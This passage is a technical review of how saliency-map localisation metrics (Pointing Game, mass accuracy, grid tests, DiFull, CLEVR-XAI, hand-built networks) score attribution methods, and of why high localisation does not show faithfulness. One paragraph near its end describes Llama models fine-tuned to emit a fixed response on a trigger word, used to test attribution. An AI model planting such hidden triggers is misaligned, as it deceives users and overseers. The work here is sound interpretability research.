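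AUC has a different weakness. It can be high even when a map's highest scores all fall outside a small object. Suppose a 224-by-224 image contains an object of 2,000 pixels, and a map gives its 2,000 highest scores to background pixels and its next 2,000 to the object. Rank accuracy is zero, but each object pixel still outscores the other 46,176 background pixels, so AUC is 0.96. Average precision, which InterpretDL's code reports alongside AUC, would be about 0.31.

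Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which makes the Pointing Game easier. Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO, and 42.6% and 19.4% on the difficult subsets. On VOC with CNN-S, one of their three networks, LRP scored 68.1%, slightly below the control. The control probably scored lower on COCO because many COCO images are crowded and because COCO uses object outlines instead of boxes. With outlines, a point in the gap under a chair no longer counts as a hit.

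In the Pointing Game, a method's margin over always choosing the image centre is more informative than its raw score. Contrastive Excitation Backprop with GoogleNet beat this baseline by 16 points on all VOC images and by 30 points on the difficult ones. Arras and colleagues cite the centre effect as a weakness of the Pointing Game, and they place objects at random in their own CLEVR-XAI images.

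### Negative scores, colours and sharpness

Suppose the 4 outside the mask in map A were −4, evidence against the class. Mass accuracy then has three possible values, depending on how the software treats negative scores. Taking absolute values gives 12/20, or 0.60. Dropping the negative pixel gives 12/16, or 0.75, which ties with map B. Adding the signed scores gives a perfect 12/12, because the −4 cancels the four 1s outside the mask.

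The signed sum is a bad choice because positive and negative scores can cancel, which can push the ratio above 1. Choosing between absolute values and dropping negatives is harder. A good map for "cat" may put strong negative scores on a dog in the same photograph, and taking absolute values counts those scores against the map. It also raises the map's score when strong evidence against "cat" falls on the cat. Dropping negatives avoids both problems but discards part of the method's output.

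Colour raises a similar difficulty because many methods give each pixel three scores, for red, green and blue, which must be merged into one. A pixel with scores of 3, −3 and 0 becomes 0 if the software adds them, 3 if it keeps the largest absolute value and 6 if it adds the absolute values. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient maps did worse with the mean over channels than with the maximum.

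Arras and colleagues tried ten merging rules and reported the best one for each method and each metric. Grad-CAM has only one channel, so there was no rule to choose, whereas each gradient method's score was the best of ten. They also chose the rule and settings using the same questions on which they reported scores, with no separate test set. They are open about this, and it is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but the scores are higher than a user would get by picking a rule in advance.

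Some of their variants square the gradient, which can greatly affect mass accuracy. Squaring every value in the two example maps moves A from 0.60 to 0.73 and B from 0.75 to 0.70, so A now scores higher. Squaring gives the high scores a larger share of the total, and A's highest score is inside the mask. The metrics based on order do not change.

*Playing the Network Backward* gives evidence of this effect on real images. One of its proposed methods, the Routing Game, has a "temperature" setting, which concentrates attribution on the strongest paths through the network when it is low. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer that cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the method's mass accuracy from 0.46 to a high of 0.72. But between 0.5 and 0.3, the share of the top 1,000 pixels inside the object, which depends only on how the map orders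 the pixels, fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

The Routing Game had the highest mass accuracy on ViT-B/16, at 0.711 against 0.644 for the best existing method. The search for settings covered 672 configurations for the Routing Game, but only 15 for LRP-γ (a standard LRP rule) and one for the plain gradient. The settings were selected on 50 images and tested on 565 others, so the lead does not come from choosing settings that happened to suit the test images, though some of it may come from the larger search.

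### Ties for the highest score

The Pointing Game needs a map with a single highest pixel, but in many maps several pixels tie for the highest score. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually divide a photograph into superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, and give every pixel in a region the same score. Methods based on a transformer's attention often give one score to each image patch.

In Quantus, when several pixels tie for the highest attribution, the map scores a hit if any of them lies on the object. This rule favours maps with large tied regions. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that the top region in its Kernel SHAP maps for ViT-B/16 had a median size of 1,031 pixels, while a typical LRP map had a single top pixel.

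The paper re-scored all the maps in two ways. One picks a pixel at random from those tied for the maximum. The other averages every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel cells before playing the pointing game. In the table, TIBAV is a method for transformers that gives one score per patch.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pixels tied for the maximum (median) | Quantus rule | One random top pixel | Common grid |
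|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| Routing Game | 1 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.888 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

Kernel SHAP scores nine points higher than LRP-γ under the Quantus rule, but four points lower with one random pixel and more than six points lower on the common grid. LIME falls from second in the table to fifth under both alternatives.

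The common grid gives every method a target of 256 pixels. It does not make the game stricter. TIBAV's maps already have this resolution and its score stays at 0.878, so a cell evidently still counts as a hit if any part of it touches the object. Averaging also removes isolated bright pixels, which probably explains the largest jump in the paper, that of LRP-γ on VGG-16. Its score rises from 0.692 under the Quantus rule, the lowest of 15 entries, to 0.908 on the grid, where it comes joint fifth.

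The explanation toolkit for MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, breaks ties differently, by taking the first maximum in reading order. For a uniform map, it therefore selects the top left pixel and almost always records a miss. Under the Quantus rule the same map always scores a hit, because all its pixels tie for the maximum and some of them lie on the object.

Methods that produce a binary mask need extra steps before the pointing game can score them. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) search for the region of a given area that best preserves the class score when everything else is blurred. To get a single highest point, they added up the masks for four different areas and blurred the sum. They used smaller areas for COCO than for VOC because its objects are smaller, so the procedure already uses some knowledge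 of object size.

### PASCAL VOC and COCO after 2016

Fong and colleagues also re-ran the Pointing Game with new code, released in the TorchRay library, and converted copies of the 2016 networks. Most scores were close to the 2016 results. On VOC with VGG16, the centre point scored 69.6% (69.5% in 2016), the plain gradient 76.3% (76.0%) and contrastive Excitation Backprop 79.9% (80.0%). The exception was deconvolution, an early relative of the gradient method, which fell from 75.5% to 67.5%, below the centre point. Zhang and colleagues had used an improved version of deconvolution, which may account for the difference.

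With newer methods in the comparison, the highest-scoring method depended on the network and the dataset. On VGG16, extremal perturbations led on VOC (88.0%) and Grad-CAM led on COCO (54.2%). On ResNet-50, contrastive Excitation Backprop led on both VOC (90.7%) and COCO (58.5%), although Grad-CAM beat it by 0.2 points on the difficult VOC images.

Later work kept the photographs but changed the scoring. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to produce a mask for each class on VOC 2007 and COCO 2014. They scored the masks with standard segmentation metrics, which suit methods whose masks have sharp edges. Rao and colleagues used the same two datasets with the energy-based score and IoU, and treated all the boxes of a class in an image as one mask. They also trained networks so that the attribution would fall inside the boxes,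 which means a higher score in their work can reflect a change in the network rather than in the attribution method.

*Playing the Network Backward* also tested attribution methods on VOC 2012, using pixel outlines for 2,743 image-class pairs. Even after re-tuning for these images, LRP-γ on ViT-B/16 had a mass accuracy of 0.40, compared with 0.64 on the paper's ImageNet photographs. Smaller objects are a likely reason. Kernel SHAP had the top Pointing Game score, 0.793. This score is not directly comparable with the 90.7% from 2019, because the network and photographs are different, outlines have replaced boxes, the 15-pixel margin is gone, and Kernel SHAP benefits from the Quantus tie rule.

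## What do tests with known evidence show?

An object mask shows where the object is in a photograph, but the classifier may have used something else. Researchers can reduce this problem by building a test in which they know beforehand which region the output can depend on. They then use that region as the mask and apply the usual localisation metrics.

In some tests, researchers control the data by generating images in which only one region contains the answer, then train an ordinary network on them. In others, they control the model by setting its weights by hand or cutting connections so that part of the input cannot affect the output. A network trained on controlled data can still learn something the researchers did not intend. Controlling the model rules this out but produces a network that nobody would otherwise use.

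### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR-XAI, a controlled dataset by Arras and colleagues, has 10,000 rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders of various sizes, colours and materials on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. Different questions about the same scene should therefore produce different attribution maps.

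To get exact outlines, Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object. They then chose the relevant outlines using the question's program, the list of operations that leads to the right answer. For the question above, the program starts with all the objects, keeps the tiny ones, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that exactly one object is left and looks up its material. The mask covers that one object. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions of this kind.

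Another 100,000 questions are complex and involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations, so it is less clear which objects are evidence. In one example, the program finds the shiny objects, picks out the shiny sphere and then finds the other objects of the same size. The strictest mask contains only the sphere. A looser one adds the objects of the same size, and a third adds every other object the program selected. Arras and colleagues used all three, plus a mask of every object in the scene.

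Arras and colleagues used a Relation Network, which passes the image through four convolutional layers and then compares every pair of positions using the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. They compared ten attribution methods, counting Excitation Backprop separately from LRP although it is a setting of LRP. They scored only maps for correct answers and left out complex questions that involve counting, on which the network was less accurate.

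| Method | Mass accuracy, simple questions | Rank accuracy, simple questions | Mass accuracy, all objects as mask | Mass accuracy, complex questions, strictest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
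| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The target of a simple question covers an average of 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Every method scores higher than that, and their scores vary much more than on most photographs.

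### What lies behind the CLEVR-XAI scores

The score for Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the reference image. The 0.71 in the table comes from a grey reference, the average colour of the training images. With a black reference, which the method's inventors used, both mass and rank accuracy were 0.27.

The likely reason is the factor $\Delta_i$ in the method's formula, the difference between a pixel and the reference. The background in these scenes is grey, so with a grey reference its $\Delta_i$ is close to zero and it gets almost no attribution, whatever the network does. This probably accounts for much of the 0.97 on the all-objects mask. Arras and colleagues similarly expect that gradient×input would have scored higher if they had centred the pixel values on zero.

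Grad-CAM scores low partly because its map is coarse. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the map for this network has 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 330 pixels, while the small target objects average 189 pixels. Much of the attribution must therefore fall outside such an object, even if the map is centred on it. The same coarseness can do little harm on photographs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on three image transformers that also end in a 7-by-7 grid. It explains the method's strong Pointing Game scores by a coarse blob landing somewhere on a large, central object.

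But resolution cannot fully explain Grad-CAM's results. On half of the simple questions, its rank accuracy was 0.01 or lower, so hardly any of its top pixels were on the target.

Object size also changes the order of the other methods. When the target covered more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, slightly above Integrated Gradients at 0.80. LRP stayed first, at 0.91.

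The scores also benefit from tuning. Arras and colleagues used the simple questions to choose the reference image, the amount of noise, the LRP rules and the way colour channels were merged. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and been little better than the plain gradient with the noise level and number of samples its inventors suggest. One standard LRP rule did very poorly when applied in every layer. Arras and colleagues kept the chosen settings for the complex questions, and the order of the methods stayed largely the same.

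They also checked whether it is fair to use masks that cover only the target object. These masks leave out shadows, for instance, and a shadow could help the network identify a shape. Colour questions avoid this problem because only the object shows its colour. On colour questions alone, LRP scored 0.87, compared with 0.85 on all questions. Excitation Backprop scored 0.82 compared with 0.80, and Integrated Gradients 0.70 compared with 0.71. These differences are small, which supports using the same masks for the other questions.

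This check does not cover how the network finds the right object. To answer a question about "the large ball", the network may have to rule out a small ball, and a network built to compare pairs of positions may well use both balls. Some attribution on other objects could then be correct, although the metric counts it as an error.

### Grids of photographs

Image grids allow a similar test with ordinary classifiers and photographs. In Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, the grid pointing game, which Böhle and Schiele had proposed with Mario Fritz a year earlier, works as follows:

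1. Choose photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
2. Put four of them, from different classes, into a 2-by-2 grid.
3. Run the network on the whole grid and make a map for one of the four classes.
4. Divide the positive attribution in that class's cell by the positive attribution in the whole grid.

For an *n*-by-*n* grid, the score for cell *i* is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

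where $P_i$ is the sum of the positive scores in cell *i*. Despite the name, nothing points at a pixel. The score is mass accuracy with a grid cell as the mask. If the four cells contain 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive attribution, the first class scores 0.6.

On an $n$-by-$n$ grid, a uniform map scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 for 2-by-2 and 0.11 for 3-by-3. The grid cells serve as masks, so nobody has to draw them. They are all the same size, so large objects no longer inflate the score, and a blob at the centre of the grid does no better than chance. Each cell includes the object's surroundings, so the score does not penalise a map that highlights the grass under a cow.

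The Focus metric, from *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021), uses mosaics of four photographs in random positions, two from the target class and two from other classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so a uniform map scores 0.5. A score of 0.6 is only slightly above chance on Focus but well above it in the grid pointing game. A map can get a perfect Focus score even if it puts no positive attribution on one of the target photographs.

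Focus discards negative attribution. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats Focus as a measure of precision and adds metrics that also give credit for negative attribution on the photographs of other classes. The added metrics work only for methods that produce signed scores.

Some papers keep the name of the grid game but change the scoring. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) counted a hit when most of the top 15,000 attributions fell in the correct cell. On 25 grids, Integrated Gradients scored 0.66 and their own method scored 0.83. Their method applies Integrated Gradients repeatedly and fixes the top features after each round. A map of random numbers would almost never put a majority in one cell, so the chance score is close to zero, and the 0.66 cannot be compared with scores that measure the share of attribution in the correct cell.

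### Results depend on the layer

Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after its last convolutional layer, while a pixel gradient goes back to the image. Rao and colleagues considered this an unfair comparison, so they applied every method at several depths, treating the earlier layers as preprocessing and stretching the resulting map over the image. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) covers seven convolutional networks. The table summarises the results for the grid pointing game.

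| Method | Applied at the image | Applied at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, gradient×input | close to chance | high, similar to Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | poor | high |
| LRP, passing back positive contributions only | high | high |
| Occlusion | mixed | better |
| RISE (random masks) | poor | poor |

Grad-CAM's usual lead over Integrated Gradients largely disappears when both explain the same part of the network.

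Integrated Gradients may still locate the evidence despite its poor results at the image, because the metric drops negative scores pixel by pixel, which can hide a clear overall difference. Suppose the pixels in the target cell score 3, −1, 3 and −1, and those in another cell score 3, −3, 3 and −3. Each cell has 6 units of positive attribution, so the target gets half of the total. If the map is first averaged within each cell, the target pixels become 1 and the others 0, so the target gets all of the positive attribution.

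Rao and colleagues found this effect when they blurred the maps. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients computed at the input image overtook Grad-CAM once they used a blur 257 pixels wide, which is wider than a grid cell. Blurring did not help gradient×input on ResNets, and they suspect this is because a normalisation step in those networks scrambles the signs.

LRP's success also depends on a setting, γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions as the score passes back through the network. At the image level, LRP localised poorly with γ at 0.01 or below and well with γ at 0.25, a common choice. Rao and colleagues think that high values preserve the pattern from the last layer, where most methods localise well anyway, and ignore the negative contributions in between. If so, LRP's high score is weak evidence of how well it explains the earlier layers.

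### Cutting the network

A serious weakness of an ordinary grid is that nothing prevents the network from using the wrong cell. Rao and colleagues give an example with two dog breeds in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of one dog also raise the class score for the other breed. An attribution for one breed may then be faithful when it highlights the other dog, even though this lowers the localisation score.

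DiFull disconnects the cells. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification output. The output for the top left cell therefore depends only on the photograph in that cell, and any attribution elsewhere is wrong. DiPart is a milder version in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each output averages only over the positions corresponding to its own photograph. Some information from neighbouring cells still reaches each output, because the area of the image that affects a position can extend across the border.

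| Test | Can other cells affect the score? | Score of a uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid pointing game, 2×2 | yes | 0.25 |
| Grid pointing game, 3×3 | yes | 0.11 |
| Focus | yes | 0.50 |
| DiPart, 2×2 | partly | 0.25 |
| DiFull, 2×2 | no | 0.25 |

A low score on an ordinary grid may mean that the attribution method is wrong, or that the network uses the wrong cell and the method correctly shows this. On DiFull the network cannot use the wrong cell, so a low score is stronger evidence that the method is wrong.

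In the DiFull grids, the bottom right photograph has the same class as the top left one, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM fails this test. For example, a learned pattern might appear with strength 4 in both corners and nowhere else, while the score for the top left photograph has a gradient of 1 in that cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the pattern by this average everywhere. Both corners get a value of 1, so half of the attribution is in a cell that cannot affect the output. Gradient×input multiplies position by position instead, which gives 4 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right.

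This averaging is harmless in many ordinary networks. Most of the seven networks that Rao and colleagues tested average over all positions right after the last convolutional layer, so the gradient is already the same at every position. Grad-CAM goes wrong when the later layers treat positions differently. The Relation Network does this when it uses the question to pick out one object, which may be why Grad-CAM so often missed the target in CLEVR-XAI.

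Gradient methods score almost perfectly on DiFull, but the test's design nearly guarantees this, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Occlusion also does well, since covering a disconnected cell changes nothing. RISE does not do well, because its random masks cover pixels in several cells at once and give them shared credit. None of these scores measures whether the attribution inside the correct cell is on the right pixels, so Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

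Whether LRP meets even the necessary condition depends on how the network is written. LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Rao and colleagues show that someone could rewrite a network so that LRP gives high scores to pixels with no influence on the output.

Grids also look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, because they have hard borders and several subjects. The high confidence threshold helps only partly, since it applies to each photograph separately. The Focus paper keeps each photograph at its usual resolution to limit the problem, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* builds its mosaics from training images for a similar reason. DiFull largely avoids the problem, because the convolutional layers never process two photographs together. But DiFull uses an artificial set of outputs, so Rao and colleagues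 added DiPart. Most methods scored similarly on the two.

### Networks built by hand

Setting every weight by hand reveals more than cutting connections, because it can also show which pixels inside a region matter. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a small convolutional network that detects patterns of 6 by 6 pixels and applies logical rules to their positions. One class requires a pattern in a particular place, another requires exactly one of two patterns, and a third requires a pattern to be absent from four places. Brandt and colleagues argue that removing every misleading cue from a training set would be harder than setting the weights.

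The comparison covered 14 methods. Integrated Gradients scored 0.93 in mass accuracy, gradient×input 0.85, the plain gradient 0.54 and Grad-CAM 0.05. When a pattern appeared in several places but only one mattered, Grad-CAM highlighted every copy, much as it does on DiFull.

Integrated Gradients did so well partly because the test suits it. Brandt and colleagues point out that the method darkens pixels, which is ideal when a class depends on a pattern being present, because black means nothing is there. A black reference was a poor choice in CLEVR-XAI, where an empty surface is grey. None of the methods fully explained the class defined by a missing pattern.

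Knowing exactly how a network works still does not determine the correct attribution map. When either of two patterns is enough for a class, Brandt and colleagues split the credit between the patterns present. This is a reasonable convention, but it is still a convention, like the choice between attribution methods for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of unit tests from software engineering, using small networks that each have one known behaviour. Most of the networks take tables of numbers as input. In one, certain features cancel the effect of others. In another, a value of zero is meaningful, as when a heart rate of zero signals cardiac arrest. The researchers derive the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero.

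On a plain weighted sum, nearly every method was exact. On the network where zero is meaningful, gradient×input had a mean squared error of 11.9, while Integrated Gradients and most of the others had none. The error follows from the gradient×input formula, which multiplies the gradient by the input and so always gives an input of zero an attribution of zero.

The most practical result was the discovery of a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. One test includes features that add the same amount to every class's raw score and so cannot change the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features no credit, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. The fault would have been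 difficult to find on photographs, because the model itself could just as well have caused a strange map.

### Does a trained network use the planted evidence?

A trained network may not follow the rule that generated its data. CLEVR-XAI contains an example among the network's wrong answers, which Arras and colleagues excluded from the scores. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". Every attribution method had a mass accuracy of 0.0 because the maps missed the ball. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. The maps that highlighted the cylinder were therefore probably right, and the error was in the mask, which marked the ball.

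The same problem can go unnoticed when a network's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues also trained networks to classify shapes and dinosaurs pasted onto textured backgrounds. In the balanced set, every object appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced set, some objects appear more often on certain backgrounds, so the background helps predict the object. The table gives the share of attribution on the object, averaged over five training runs.

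| Network and data | DeepLIFT | Gradient×input | Integrated Gradients | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, balanced | 0.944 | 0.955 | 0.949 | 0.862 |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.925 |
| Transformer, balanced | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.675 | 0.818 |
| Transformer, imbalanced | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.491 | 0.958 |

The attribution methods are the same in every row, yet their scores fall by more than 0.4 when the convolutional network can use the background. Someone who had the imbalanced images would blame the methods for the low scores if they assumed that a network with 92.5% accuracy must be using the objects. The balanced transformer is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers are freer to use distant parts of the image, but the methods might also work less well on them.

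Balancing the data removes only the cues that designers think of. Baer's (2026) *xaitimesynth* generates time series, such as sensor readings, by adding a distinctive pattern to background noise, and records the pattern's position as the mask. Baer warns that the classes can still differ in other ways, such as in the overall statistics of the signal, and that a network may learn those differences instead of the pattern.

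The package's example may contain such a difference. It has 100 time points, with a single bump in one class and an oscillation in the other, and rescales the data to a mean of zero. If it rescales each series separately, this shifts the rest of the bump series below zero but leaves the rest of the oscillation series near zero, because the oscillation averages out. A network could then tell the classes apart from points outside the mask. Training a network on the rescaled series with the pattern cut out would show whether this happens.

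High accuracy makes it likely that a model relies on the planted pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes, but that condition must be checked. Hand-built networks and DiFull don't need this check because their designers know from the construction what the output can depend on.

### Do the results carry over?

Lee and colleagues concede that performance on a hand-built network may not represent real-world performance. They reply that only such networks guarantee the expected behaviour, that the behaviours they test also occur in practice, and that they provide trained versions for comparison.

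Those comparisons justify the worry. On the task with cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. Sampled Shapley values had errors of 0.055 and 0.068, respectively, so they were clearly better on the hand-built network but roughly tied with Integrated Gradients on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that their construction, in which a cancelled feature switches a neuron off completely, is unusually difficult for gradient-based methods, and that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

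Ordinary image datasets have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) found that metric results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another, so a ranking based on real photographs may not be general. Rao and colleagues have better evidence that their grid results transfer, because the results were similar across seven networks and on a second dataset of small images. However, all seven networks were convolutional. *DAVE* (2026) has since used the grid pointing game to compare methods for image transformers.

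It is safer to generalise from a method's failures in these tests than from its ranking. If Grad-CAM highlights a cell that cannot affect the output, then it can make that kind of error, and its formula shows which other networks could produce the same error. A high score in a toy setting does not give comparable assurance that the method will work on other networks.

Lee and colleagues' test for language models shows that scores can change greatly even when the ranking of methods stays the same. They fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. On the version that responds to the trigger more reliably, removing one feature at a time scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On the other version, the five methods ranked in the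 same order, but the best score was 0.08.

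## Does a high localisation score show that a map is faithful?

A high localisation score shows that most of the attribution, or at least its highest point, falls inside the object mask. Treating this as evidence of faithfulness involves a further argument:

1. People marked the object in the image.
2. The map puts its attribution on the marked pixels.
3. Therefore the map shows what the model used.

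A high localisation score shows that a map is faithful only if we also know that the model used the object and nothing else. Localisation scores don't test this, because their formulas include the map and the mask but not the model. Two models that produce the same map for an image get the same score, even if one recognises boats and the other recognises water.

Researchers still infer from a high localisation score that a map is faithful. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method trained to do well on deletion and insertion, two tests that remove or restore the highest-scoring pixels. The paper also compares the maps with object outlines from ImageNet and concludes that they reflect object positions and are "not an artifact" of the training objective. The comparison supports the claim about object positions but is weak evidence for the claim about the training objective, because a map could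 follow the object closely and still misrepresent the classifier. The method also did well on two other removal tests that it was not trained on, which is better evidence for the second claim.

### Four cases

Suppose the model relies on either the object or the background, and the map highlights one or the other.

| Model relies on | Map highlights | Localisation score | Is the map faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
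| object | object | high | yes |
| object | background | low | no |
| background | object | high | no |
| background | background | low | yes |

The score matches faithfulness in the first two rows, but in the last two the unfaithful map scores high and the faithful map scores low. The map in the last row scores low because it highlights a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in this dataset but is unrelated to the object.

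Localisation scores can favour the less faithful method even when shortcuts are rare. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 80 of 100 images and on the background in the other 20. A perfectly faithful method would get 80 hits in the Pointing Game, while a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier could get 100.

Real models often use both the object and its background, and even a model that uses only the object may not use all of it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the region a map should highlight depends on the question. Fur texture may explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". A mask of the whole dog marks the same region for both questions.

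### Shortcuts in medical images

Shortcuts are common enough in medical imaging for the last two rows to matter. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes coloured patches in some photographs of a widely used skin-lesion dataset. Medical staff probably put them there, and a network trained without precautions typically learns to associate them with one class. A faithful map for such a network would highlight the patch, but a localisation score based on the lesion's outline would count that as an error.

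Software can create a shortcut too. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025) examines skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything outside the brain from a scan. The researchers trained the same network design on eight versions of the scans, some with the skull, some without it, and some reduced to black and white. The attribution maps and the altered inputs showed that the networks used the brain contours created by skull-stripping. The maps that revealed this would have scored poorly against a mask of the hippocampus, which the disease affects early.

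The contour is not pure background, however. The journal version, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, notes that the contour steers the network towards brain volume, an established sign of the disease. Deciding whether this makes the contour a legitimate cue takes medical judgement, but drawing a mask makes that decision without discussion.

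Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, report the clearest example for localisation metrics, because the dataset comes with tumour masks. They classified the type of tumour with high accuracy using no information about the tumour. They suggest this was possible because radiologists chose which two-dimensional slices to include. For instance, a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour has to pass through the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy is a clue to the tumour type.

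This shows that the rest of the image is enough to predict the type of tumour, but a network trained on the dataset could still learn from the tumour alone, its surroundings alone or both.

### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used the same dataset to test whether localisation and faithfulness improve together. Explanation regularisation adds a term to the training objective that rewards attribution maps of a certain kind. The version they used, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the image, so flipping a scan should also flip its map.

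For image *i* in a batch, training flips and crops the image at random and computes

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the transformed map of image *i* and the map of the transformed image *j*. The constant τ was 0.5 and a batch had 16 images. If all the maps in a batch look alike, $L_i$ is log 16, or 2.77. If the two maps of image *i* match perfectly and have nothing in common with the others, $L_i$ is 1.11. The full objective is the usual classification loss plus 0.25 times the sum of the $L_i$ terms.

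The formula has no term for tumours, and training did not use the tumour masks. A map that always highlighted the edge of the skull could satisfy the formula, as long as the highlight moved with the skull and differed enough between images.

Akter and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks, one with the extra term and one without, on 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They repeated this over five splits of the data, with no patient appearing in both the training and test images. The table gives the averages for the test images. IROF removes whole regions, starting with the highest-scoring.

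| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing Game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose, by 8.8 and 6.8 percentage points. Of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between splits (about 0.07), so they may be noise. Akter and colleagues conclude that the localisation gain should not count as a general gain in faithfulness.

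That conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show why localisation improved. CGC changes the network as well as its maps. The new network may rely more on the tumour, with Grad-CAM maps about as faithful as before. Localisation would then rise while faithfulness stayed flat, as in the table, and the better localisation would reflect an improvement in the network. Alternatively, the network may rely on the same evidence as before, and only the maps may have changed. Covering the tumours in the test images and comparing how much accuracy each network loses would help distinguish these explanations without requiring an attribution map.

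The results for individual tumour types are stranger than the averages. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the Pointing Game score was only 7% with ordinary training and 13% with CGC. The networks may be recognising the slice rather than the tumour. The maps may also be too coarse, because Grad-CAM has only 12 by 12 cells at this image size. Akter and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the networks used evidence outside the tumour.

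With ordinary training, the pituitary maps also had the best scores of the three tumour types on deletion (0.07) and IROF (0.91), but the worst on insertion (0.43). So the maps that were worst at finding the tumour looked the most faithful on two of the three tests. The network may stop predicting "pituitary" as soon as almost any part of the image is missing, whichever pixels the map ranks first. Random control maps would have shown whether this was the reason, but the comparison didn't include any.

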